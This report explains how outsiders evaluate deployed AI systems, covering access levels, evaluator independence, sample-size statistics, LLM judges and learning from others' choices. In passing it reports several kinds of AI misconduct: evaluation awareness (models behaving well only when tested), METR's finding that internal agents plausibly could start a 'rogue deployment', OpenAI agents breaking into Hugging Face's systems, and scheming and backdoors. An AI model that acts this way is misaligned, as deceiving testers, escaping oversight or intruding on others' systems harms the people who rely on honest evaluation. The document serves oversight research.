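# How independent evaluation affects what others learn about deployed AI systems

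## What outsiders can observe about a deployed AI system

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of AI systems by people outside the companies that build them. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The companies that train these models keep much of their design, testing and daily operation confidential, so people who use, buy or regulate a system see only a small part of what it does. They infer the rest from signals. A signal is any observation whose probability depends on how the system behaves, such as a wrong answer in a chat, a test score, a news report about an accident, or a rival firm's decision to drop the product.

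### Behaviour as a set of probabilities

A language model may give different replies to the same question. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it draws one fragment at a time until the reply is complete. An AI agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser, acts on text drawn in the same way. The system's behaviour is therefore a set of probabilities over actions.

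The probability that a deployed system gives a particular reply depends on the prompt, the system's setup and the version being served. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, notes that repeating a developer's tests can reveal a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt's wording. The temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, can also change results. An assistant with web search will answer a question about yesterday's news differently from one without it. Safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help, also change the replies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten governments' institutes, warns that a provider may serve a degraded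 version of a model because of compression, software bugs or a changed configuration, and that average scores may not reveal it.

Nobody can answer "how does this assistant behave?" without knowing the setting and whether the question is about a rate or a possibility. Suppose a user asks a free assistant how many people died in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake and notices that the figure is wrong. The error shows that the assistant can get a death toll wrong, but it is little evidence of how often it does. Evaluators also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when someone gets the best out of it, from propensity. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses "propensity" to mean what models will try to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never do so unasked.

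What outsiders can observe also depends on whether they are studying a model, a deployed system or an internally used model. The model is the trained network itself. A deployed system is the model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and settings through which people use it, so two products built on one model can behave quite differently. An internally used model is one that the developer's own staff run, sometimes before release and sometimes with no release planned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts internal use as a form of deployment and notes that developers might keep certain dangerous systems in-house or give only selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. Testing the public product then has limited value because it is not the riskiest system. For its *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR obtained access to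 the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The public could not have gathered evidence for or against this conclusion by using the companies' chat products.

### What each observer sees

Users see only their own conversations, and they usually cannot tell which safeguards acted on a reply or whether the provider recently changed the system. Their advantage is that they encounter the system in real use, including in situations that no tester thought of.

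A business customer sees more. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on a model can log prompts, replies, tool calls and errors, and count failures across thousands of its own exchanges. It can also run trials before it signs a contract and read the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that these cards can give little detail on how the developer reached the results. The firm also cannot see whether other customers have the same problems.

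How much of a system regulators and evaluators can observe depends on their level of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal material, such as the model's written reasoning or samples from internal logs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training produced), the training data and the rest of the internals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places users and outside researchers at the black-box level, trusted third-party auditors at grey-box, regulators at grey-box or white-box, and the developer's own teams at white-box. These levels are typical, but they don't entitle anyone to access. Brundage and colleagues say that most third-party evaluations today are black-box.

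These levels are not a ranking from ignorance to knowledge. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that no single actor has complete visibility, since real use can bring out behaviour that controlled testing does not. Someone with full access to the weights may still not know how the system will behave when a million people ask it for help with their tax returns.

### Private and public signals

A user who gets a wrong death toll from an AI assistant has received a private signal, meaning one that only she saw. It may lead her to check the next answer, but it doesn't warn the next person who asks, and she can't tell whether she was unlucky or the assistant regularly fails on this sort of question. A public signal, such as a published test result, is visible to everyone who needs it.

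The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 public broadcasters, working with the EBU, put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. All used the same 30 core questions, translated where necessary, and could add their own, which brought the total to 3,113 answers. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. Of the 2,709 core answers they rated, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue. The press release, the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the same 45 per cent alongside "more than 3,000 responses", so anyone who reads only the release will think the percentage is based on more answers than it is.

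Results varied widely around the average, both by assistant and by question. Gemini's answers had significant issues 76 per cent of the time, mostly because of bad sourcing, against 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47 per cent of answers about the Myanmar death toll. Our user can now see that her bad answer was not unusual for a fast-moving story, which she could not have learned from her own screen.

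The broadcasters' figure of 45 per cent is weak evidence for someone who now asks a paid assistant about contract law. The broadcasters tested free products on news and told them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the companies have since replaced many of the models. Rates can also change quickly. In the BBC's share of the work, significant issues fell from 51 per cent in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in the second.

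A signal is public if outsiders can see it, regardless of its quality. Even a careless test is public if it appears on a popular website. When a thorough report goes only to a developer's board, everyone else learns nothing from it until someone publishes at least a summary.

### The methods and the people who use them

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. Four more specific methods recur throughout the field.

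Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The red-teamer plays an attacker or an unlucky user and keeps trying until the system fails. Finding a failure proves that it is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into it.

An auditor checks stated claims or standards against evidence, often with access that the public lacks. For instance, if a developer says it tests every release for a certain danger, the auditor looks for records that confirm this. Audits vary greatly in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for how much confidence each one justifies.

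Monitoring means observing a system over time in real use. It can reveal changes that a single test misses, such as an update that makes answers worse or people starting to use the system for a purpose nobody planned. The EBU wants to repeat its news study on a rolling basis, which would bring it closer to monitoring.

An incident investigation traces the causes of a known event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR then set out questions that an independent investigation should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and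 interview staff, and a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

The same evaluation methods mean different things depending on who uses them. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own product. Its staff know the system best and have the fullest access, but they work for a company that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. In second-party evaluation, the evaluator has a direct stake in the deal, traditionally as a customer inspecting a supplier, though some writers on AI also use the term for contractors the developer hires. In third-party evaluation, the evaluator is neither the developer nor its customer.

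People apply these labels loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, counts outsiders lending a developer extra expertise or staff for its own testing as third-party assessment, although this is closer to second-party evaluation. A third-party evaluator is also not necessarily independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working over time. The news study meets the first of these conditions in relation to the AI companies. However, the broadcasters have their own interest in the subject because they want more control over how assistants use their journalism. Readers may fairly bear that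 in mind when journalists judge how well an assistant has treated their work.

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in an NPR interview that the field of independent evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide in 2026. METR, one of the best known, studies how much AI agents can do on their own and, increasingly, whether developers could lose control of them. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer and the other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and computing credit, and NPR notes METR's own disclosure that such benefits encourage cordial relations with the companies. METR's *Updates* show that in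 2026, besides testing models, its staff reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

London-based Apollo Research focuses on scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit research group in the United States, builds tools for examining models. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Both countries belong to the international network. UK AISI (2026) announced the network's first guidance document for third-party evaluators around the time the network met in Seoul.

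Institutes in such a network do not all see the same things. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 joint test of AI agents, including its main testing. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. A few embedded evaluators have recently begun working inside a developer, with access to internal systems.

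### How much a signal is worth

Informativeness is how strongly a signal separates one account of the system's behaviour from another. For example, one smoke alarm might ring in nine fires out of ten, but also on most mornings when somebody makes toast. Another might miss three fires in ten but hardly ever ring without a fire. A ring from the second alarm is a better reason to leave the house, even though the first alarm catches more fires, because informativeness depends on how much more often an alarm rings when there is a fire than when there is none. The two possible results of one test can also differ in informativeness. A ring from the second alarm leaves little doubt that there is a fire, but its silence is weaker evidence that there is none, because it misses three fires in ten.

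A single wrong answer about an earthquake is weak evidence that an AI assistant is poor. Good assistants also give wrong answers, though less often, so one error should shift a user's opinion only somewhat. Thousands of rated answers can be much stronger evidence, because a good assistant would be very unlikely to fail on close to half of them. But 2,709 answers to 30 questions provide less information than 2,709 answers to different questions would, because answers to the same question tend to be wrong together.

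Some tests give the same result for models that differ. The international network advises evaluators to watch for saturated benchmarks, on which all the leading models score too highly to be told apart, and for models that trained on the test questions. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make results uninformative. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass regardless of how it behaves in use, so the pass is very weak evidence. NPR quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who fears that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are nonetheless among the best evidence the industry has about safety. The two views are compatible if the other evidence is poor.

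The theory of how fast people learn from signals of a given informativeness comes from economics. Economists proved its results about markets, reputations and abstract groups of observers, so any application to AI systems is an inference. In the standard models, the thing people are learning about stays the same while they learn. AI developers, however, keep changing their products, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

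## Calculating how much evidence a question needs

How many times a tester has to try a system depends on which hypotheses about its behaviour she wants to tell apart and how sure she needs to be. Suppose a clinic is considering an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines, and wants to know how often it recommends a dangerous dose. One hypothesis is that 1 per cent of its answers are dangerous, and the other is that 0.1 per cent are. The true rate could be different, but comparing two fixed rates keeps the calculation simple. The figures for the clinic are this report's own calculations, not results from a published test.

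### From odds to a number of trials

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A dangerous answer is ten times as probable at a 1 per cent failure rate as at 0.1 per cent, so its likelihood ratio is 10. A safe answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. If the clinic starts at even odds, one dangerous answer changes the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, while one safe answer leaves them almost even.

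With independent trials, the clinic multiplies the likelihood ratios together. Taking logarithms makes this easier because the evidence can then be added. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) explain in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that the log-likelihood ratio of a repeated experiment is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of its parts. In natural logarithms, each dangerous answer adds 2.303 and each safe answer subtracts 0.00905, so one dangerous answer cancels out about 254 safe ones. The logarithm of even odds is zero, and the logarithm of 99 to 1 odds is 4.595.

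The next step is to find the average gain per trial. If the true rate is 1 per cent, this is

0.01 × 2.303 + 0.99 × (−0.00905) ≈ 0.0141.

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true hypothesis and Q is the alternative, it is the sum of P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)] over all possible results x. The number of trials needed is roughly the required log-odds divided by this average, which here is 4.595/0.0141, or about 330.

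The divergence changes if P and Q swap places. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the average gain towards the correct answer is only 0.0067 per trial, and the clinic needs about 680 trials to reach 99 to 1. Good systems take more trials to identify than bad ones because a safe answer is much weaker evidence than a failure. The number of trials also depends on the starting odds. A clinic that initially thinks the lower rate is nine times as likely would need about 480 trials, rather than 330, to reach 99 to 1 in favour of the higher rate.

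Rarer failures take more trials to detect. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent takes about 3,300 trials when the higher rate is true. Each failure still has a likelihood ratio of 10, but failures now occur a tenth as often.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot at this scale. After 330 trials, the clinic would need at least four dangerous answers to reach 99 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate produces four or more only about 42 per cent of the time. The division also slightly understates the average wait, because each failure adds 2.303 at once and usually carries the total past the target.

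### Fixing the number of trials in advance

The figure of 330 applies to a tester who can keep going until she has enough evidence. Often she can't, because she has to agree a budget first. She then runs a fixed number of trials, n, and picks whichever hypothesis the results favour. Her average probability of being wrong shrinks roughly as e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information:

C = −min over s from 0 to 1 of ln Σ P(x)^s Q(x)^(1−s).

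For the clinic's two rates, C is about 0.0024, around a sixth of the Kullback-Leibler gain. The Chernoff rate is lower because a fixed plan has to allow for unlucky samples in both directions, whereas an open-ended tester keeps testing when the results are ambiguous. The exponential formula gives about 1,900 trials for a 1 per cent chance of error, but it overestimates the number needed for samples of this size. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1,100. If the tester instead fixes the chance of one kind of error, the chance of the other kind shrinks at a rate equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

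### When a test finds no failures

Many tests for rare failures find none. By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule follows from the probability that a system with failure rate p gives n safe answers in a row, which is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It therefore takes about 300 safe answers to bound the rate at 1 per cent and about 3,000 to bound it at 0.1 per cent. A developer that reports no failures in 100 trials has ruled out only rates above about 3 per cent.

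This bound is different from the odds between the clinic's two hypotheses. If the clinic started at even odds, the lower rate is about 15 times as likely as the higher one after 300 safe answers. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 508 safe answers in a row. Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Graders that make mistakes

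The calculation so far assumes that the clinic knows which answers are dangerous. In practice somebody has to check them, and when there are thousands, evaluators often use another language model, usually called an LLM judge. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, it flags 1.89 per cent of all answers. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, it flags 1.09 per cent. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, compared with 10 for a confirmed failure, so the clinic needs about 1,900 trials instead of 330.

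Most of this loss comes from safe answers that the judge wrongly flags. A judge that missed one failure in ten but never flagged a safe answer would need about 360 trials, while one that caught every failure but flagged 1 per cent of safe answers would need about 1,560. When nearly all the answers are safe, wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces as many flags as the real failures do. Someone choosing a judge to look for rare failures should therefore care more about how often it flags safe answers than about the occasional miss, at least when it catches most failures.

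There is a standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge catches and specificity is the share of safe answers that it leaves alone. With the clinic's judge, a flagged rate of 1.89 per cent becomes (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89, which is 1 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relationship in the other direction. It converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the highest acceptable rate of flags, so the tester can work with the judge's output directly.

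The correction needs good estimates of the judge's error rates, which come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled. If the clinic's judge wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of safe answers rather than 1 per cent, the same flagged rate implies a true failure rate of 0.44 per cent, less than half the previous estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore combines the correction with a confidence interval and a way of choosing which kinds of answer to label for calibration.

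The variance of the corrected estimate rises quickly as the judge becomes less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that this variance grows as 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If J falls from 0.89 to 0.19, the variance rises about 22-fold, other things being equal. The paper also cites earlier research showing that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one.

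A J as low as 0.19 is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check AI agents handling customers' transactions, found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If such a judge flags 10 per cent of cases, the true defect rate could be 29 to 56 per cent. This range is only illustrative, because it mixes a rate measured over patterns with one measured over individual turns of conversation and assumes values for specificity. The study concludes more firmly that a rate of zero from such a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human checks. The rule of three doesn't help here, because it applies only to failures that somebody would have noticed.

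### Trials that repeat one another

These calculations treat the trials as independent, but test prompts are often variations of the same question. An evaluator might write ten questions about medicines and ask each in ten ways. If the assistant gives the right dose of paracetamol in answer to one version, it will probably get most of the other versions right too.

The usual measure of the overlap is the intra-class correlation, ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. At ρ = 0, questions in the same group are no more alike than questions in different groups, and at ρ = 1, each group provides only as much information as a single question. With m trials in each group, grouping multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ. Dividing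 the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 100 trials in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 18.

More rephrasings won't help much, so the tester should write new questions instead. Doubling the size of each group to 20 raises the effective sample from 18 to 19, and adding more rephrasings can never raise it above 20. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for a single group, where the number of judgments needed goes to infinity as the desired effective sample approaches 1/ρ.

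*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for recommending repairs to industrial equipment, shows how large the effect can be. Its questions come from a set of maintenance rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged 0.90. The design effect was about 40, so the full benchmark provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error for a model that gets 75 per cent right from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. None of the differences between the four closest pairs of leading models was statistically significant once the analysis counted rules instead of questions.

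*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also checked data from Arena, a platform where people vote between two models' answers. Allowing for repeated prompts made almost no difference there because users rarely reused them. Correlation could matter more in the broadcasters' news study, which has about 90 answers to each core question. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.1, the study's 2,709 core answers would be worth about 270 independent ones. That value of ρ is an assumption, but anyone with the individual ratings could estimate the actual value.

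Analysts can also correct the margin of error directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that uses the observed similarity of scores within each group. The design effect is less exact for rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it a first-order approximation in calculations like the clinic's, and prefers a model that includes the correlation from the start.

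The same work discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 held-out prompts (1.2 per cent) drew a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. That percentage counts prompts rather than responses. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad, but the card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate that a user would experience.

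### Checking the results as they arrive

Testers like to look at results early. If the first 50 answers include five dangerous ones, for example, the clinic shouldn't spend money on another 1,000. But an ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who repeats it after every answer and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

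The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios as the results come in and stops when the product crosses an upper limit, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favours the other. The clinic was doing this when it kept a running total and waited for 99 to 1.

Anytime-valid tests extend the idea to cases where nobody has specified when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the quantity these tests track as the money held by a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. She starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that her money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm therefore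 rejects the hypothesis only once the gambler has 20 units. In the clinic's case, if the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the running ratio has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, however often anyone looks.

Some Bayesians think none of this is necessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection, because they depend only on the starting beliefs and the likelihood of the data. Its method still requires a random order of questions and a model that does not change during the test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayesian evidence is immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the hypotheses and starting beliefs. The clinic gets the Bayesian odds and the false-alarm guarantee from the same calculation when there are two fixed failure rates, but with a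 range of possible rates, the guarantee may depend on how the tester spreads her initial belief over them.

Some sequential tests detect real differences less often than conventional ones. In an example in *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), a conventional test with 100 observations detects a real difference 91 per cent of the time, while a version of Wald's test that can stop at any point up to the hundredth observation detects it 79 per cent of the time. That loss comes from the choice of test, not from the freedom to stop early. The paper shows how to turn any valid test with a fixed number of observations into an anytime-valid test that matches it once all the observations are in.

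Zhou and colleagues apply anytime-valid tests to audits in which the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results. The auditor bets against the claim that the system meets a target score on every sizeable group of inputs (at least 5 per cent of the total in their experiments). If her winnings get high enough, she has shown that at least one such group misses the target. A second bet tests whether her search strategy would eventually find one.

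In one experiment, researchers used an automated auditor to test a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent depending on the category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the best version of the test needed fewer labels than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

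Some of their audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations, compared with the clinic's 330, because the failures were much more common. If an auditor samples only from a group with 58 per cent accuracy and compares it with a target of 83 per cent, the average gain is about 0.17 per case, and she reaches 20 to 1 after about 17 cases (own arithmetic). A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers would not show up in a sample that small. Clearing a system takes even longer. Zhou and colleagues proved that an auditor using any valid test of this kind cannot usefully pass a system before she has used up her preset search budget. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed faulty systems. The statistics were correct, since the system had passed that particular audit, but a reader could easily take the pass as proof that it had no weak groups.

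Sequential tests can also compare two versions of a model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for a regulator who has certified a model and can later query it only from outside. The regulator sends the same prompts to the certified and current versions, scores the replies, and bets that the scores differ. The researchers retrained three small open models to remove their safety training and scored their replies for toxicity. On Meta's Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80 per cent of the time using up to 2,000 samples, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent. The test is not designed to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts almost never set them off.

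Newer methods try to reduce how many answers people have to label. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a cheap model to predict scores on a fixed pool of questions, concentrates labelling where the predictions are likely to be wrong, and then corrects for having chosen those questions more often. It reached its target precision with 54 to 62 per cent fewer labelled answers than the methods it was compared with. The size of the pool still limits how precisely the tester can estimate performance in real use. With 1,000 questions, and half of a 5 per cent error allowance reserved for generalising from the pool to real use, the method adds almost 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate (own arithmetic from its formula), which is far too much for the clinic. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) addresses the related problem of deciding whether an update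 has made a model better, worse or no different within a set tolerance.

### When one signal is better for every decision

The Kullback-Leibler gain gives every signal a number, which can be used to rank tests. The mathematician David Blackwell set a stricter standard in the early 1950s, under which one signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever her options, potential losses and starting beliefs. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) explains, he proved that this is true exactly when the second signal is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce it by adding noise to the first signal without knowing anything more about the truth.

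For example, someone who knows which answers were dangerous could imitate the clinic's LLM judge by randomly ignoring one dangerous answer in ten and flagging one safe answer in a hundred. So for any decision, knowing which answers were dangerous is at least as good as having the judge's flags, if both cost the same.

In most pairs of tests, neither is a garbling of the other. For example, suppose Test A catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems but also fails 20 per cent of safe ones, while Test B catches 60 per cent of unsafe systems and fails only 1 per cent of safe ones. Suppose also that half of all systems are unsafe, and that a hospital loses 4 units if it adopts an unsafe system and 1 unit if it rejects a safe one. Its average loss is 0.30 with Test A. With Test B, its best option is to reject every system, for an average loss of 0.50. A company that loses 1 unit if it adopts an unsafe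 system and 4 units if it rejects a safe one has an average loss of 0.45 with Test A and 0.22 with Test B. The hospital should therefore buy Test A and the company Test B (own arithmetic).

Even when tests are compared by Kullback-Leibler gain, which one is better depends on whether the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, Test B provides more evidence of that, with a gain of 2.09 per use compared with 1.15 for Test A. If it is safe, Test A provides more evidence, with a gain of 1.36 per use compared with 0.86 for Test B.

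Economists have tried to rank more pairs of tests by loosening the requirements for ranking one above the other. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which considers only decisions where a higher action suits a higher state, such as choosing stricter safeguards for a more dangerous system. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) relaxes the garbling condition, and its order matches how useful tests are to a decision-maker who faces changing conditions and can repeat the same test many times before acting.

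Repetition can also settle a comparison between two tests that a single use leaves open. Mu and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which one test gives a conclusive answer half the time and no information otherwise, while another always answers and is right 90 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, a single use leaves an error rate of 25 per cent with the first test and 10 per cent with the second. After ten independent uses, the rates are about 0.05 per cent and 0.09 per cent (own arithmetic). Mu and colleagues showed that, apart from borderline cases, one test is better than another for every decision in large enough samples exactly when it scores higher on all the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A higher Kullback-Leibler gain alone is therefore not enough.

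## Turning users' private experience into shared evidence

The clinic that wanted to know how often its medicines assistant recommends a dangerous dose needed about 1,100 trials to keep its chance of error at 1 per cent. If 100 clinics use the same assistant and pool their checked answers, each needs to contribute only about 11. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule that n people who see all of one another's independent signals learn n times as fast as one person alone. If r is the Chernoff information of one signal, sharing lowers the chance of a wrong choice after t periods from roughly e^(−rt) to roughly e^(−nrt).

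Users of AI systems rarely share evidence like this. More often, they see a colleague switch to another assistant or a rival firm renew its contract. Economists call learning from such choices observational learning and have found that it can be extremely slow.

### What a choice leaves out

When a clinic keeps using an AI assistant, other clinics can't tell whether it based that choice on checking 2,000 answers or five. Such choices also become less informative over time, because people start to copy one another.

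Suppose people decide in turn whether to keep an assistant, and each has one private signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. The first person follows her signal, as does anyone later whose evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should copy them even if his own signal disagrees, because two signals outweigh one. He would have made that choice whatever his signal was, so the fourth person learns nothing from it and copies too, as does everyone after her. People deciding this way settle on the wrong choice about 31 per cent of the time. If 100 people pooled their signals instead, they would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

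### How slowly the evidence grows

That herd lasts forever because no private signal is strong enough to break it. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) studies the more hopeful case in which signals of any strength can occur. People still decide one at a time after seeing all the earlier choices, but somebody eventually gets a signal strong enough to break a wrong herd, and in the end everyone chooses correctly.

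An outsider who sees only people's choices learns the truth more slowly as evidence accumulates. Let ℓ be the log-odds in favour of the truth that the outsider would reach from those choices. Once ℓ is large, each further correct choice adds to it approximately the probability that, if the truth were the other way round, a person would get a private signal strong enough to outweigh ℓ. A choice is informative only to the extent that the person might have chosen differently. That becomes less likely as ℓ grows, so each choice adds less than the one before.

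Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz proved that ℓ always grows more slowly than the number of people, t. For Gaussian (bell-curve) signals, ℓ grows in proportion to the square root of log t. If the number of people rises from 100 to 10,000, shared signals provide 100 times as much evidence, while visible choices provide only about 1.4 times as much (√(log 10,000/log 100)). Doubling the evidence from the first 100 choices would take 100 million people (own arithmetic). These ratios are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of large t.

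Gaussian signals are an unfavourable case because very strong ones are rare. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also showed that, with some other distributions, learning from choices can come arbitrarily close to the speed of learning from signals. This suggests that people may learn faster from one another's choices about an AI product when its failures are unmistakable. A law firm that finds invented cases in a court filing will probably drop the assistant however popular it is, and other firms can learn something from that decision. Users have a weaker reason to leave an assistant that flatters them slightly.

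### Groups that keep choosing

Most users decide more than once and gain experience between decisions. Harel and colleagues studied a model in which each member of a group gets a new private signal every period, makes a choice, and sees what everyone else chose. They proved that the group's learning rate has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the group's size. With Gaussian signals, four people who share their signals eventually do better than a group of any size that shares only choices.

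The limit is the smaller of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the hypotheses. For the clinic's failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the limit is 0.0067 per answer, while the Chernoff information for a clinic on its own is 0.0024. If the model applied to clinics, three clinics that pooled their checked answers would eventually learn faster than 1,000 clinics that only watched which of the others kept the assistant (own arithmetic).

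The cause is what Harel and colleagues call rational groupthink. A wrong consensus can form by chance in the first few periods. Members then need strong private evidence to break with it, and every period in which nobody does strengthens it a little. If the consensus lasts long enough, each member's own signals will almost certainly point firmly to the right choice, but everyone still goes along with the group because the others' choices seem to outweigh those signals.

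A group can lose much of its information almost at once. Harel and colleagues also considered increasingly large groups that receive the same total amount of information in each period, so each member receives less as the group grows. In a very large group, everyone almost certainly repeats the first period's majority choice in the periods that follow. In their example, that majority is right at most 84 per cent of the time. Pooling everyone's signals would give the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time after ten periods (own arithmetic).

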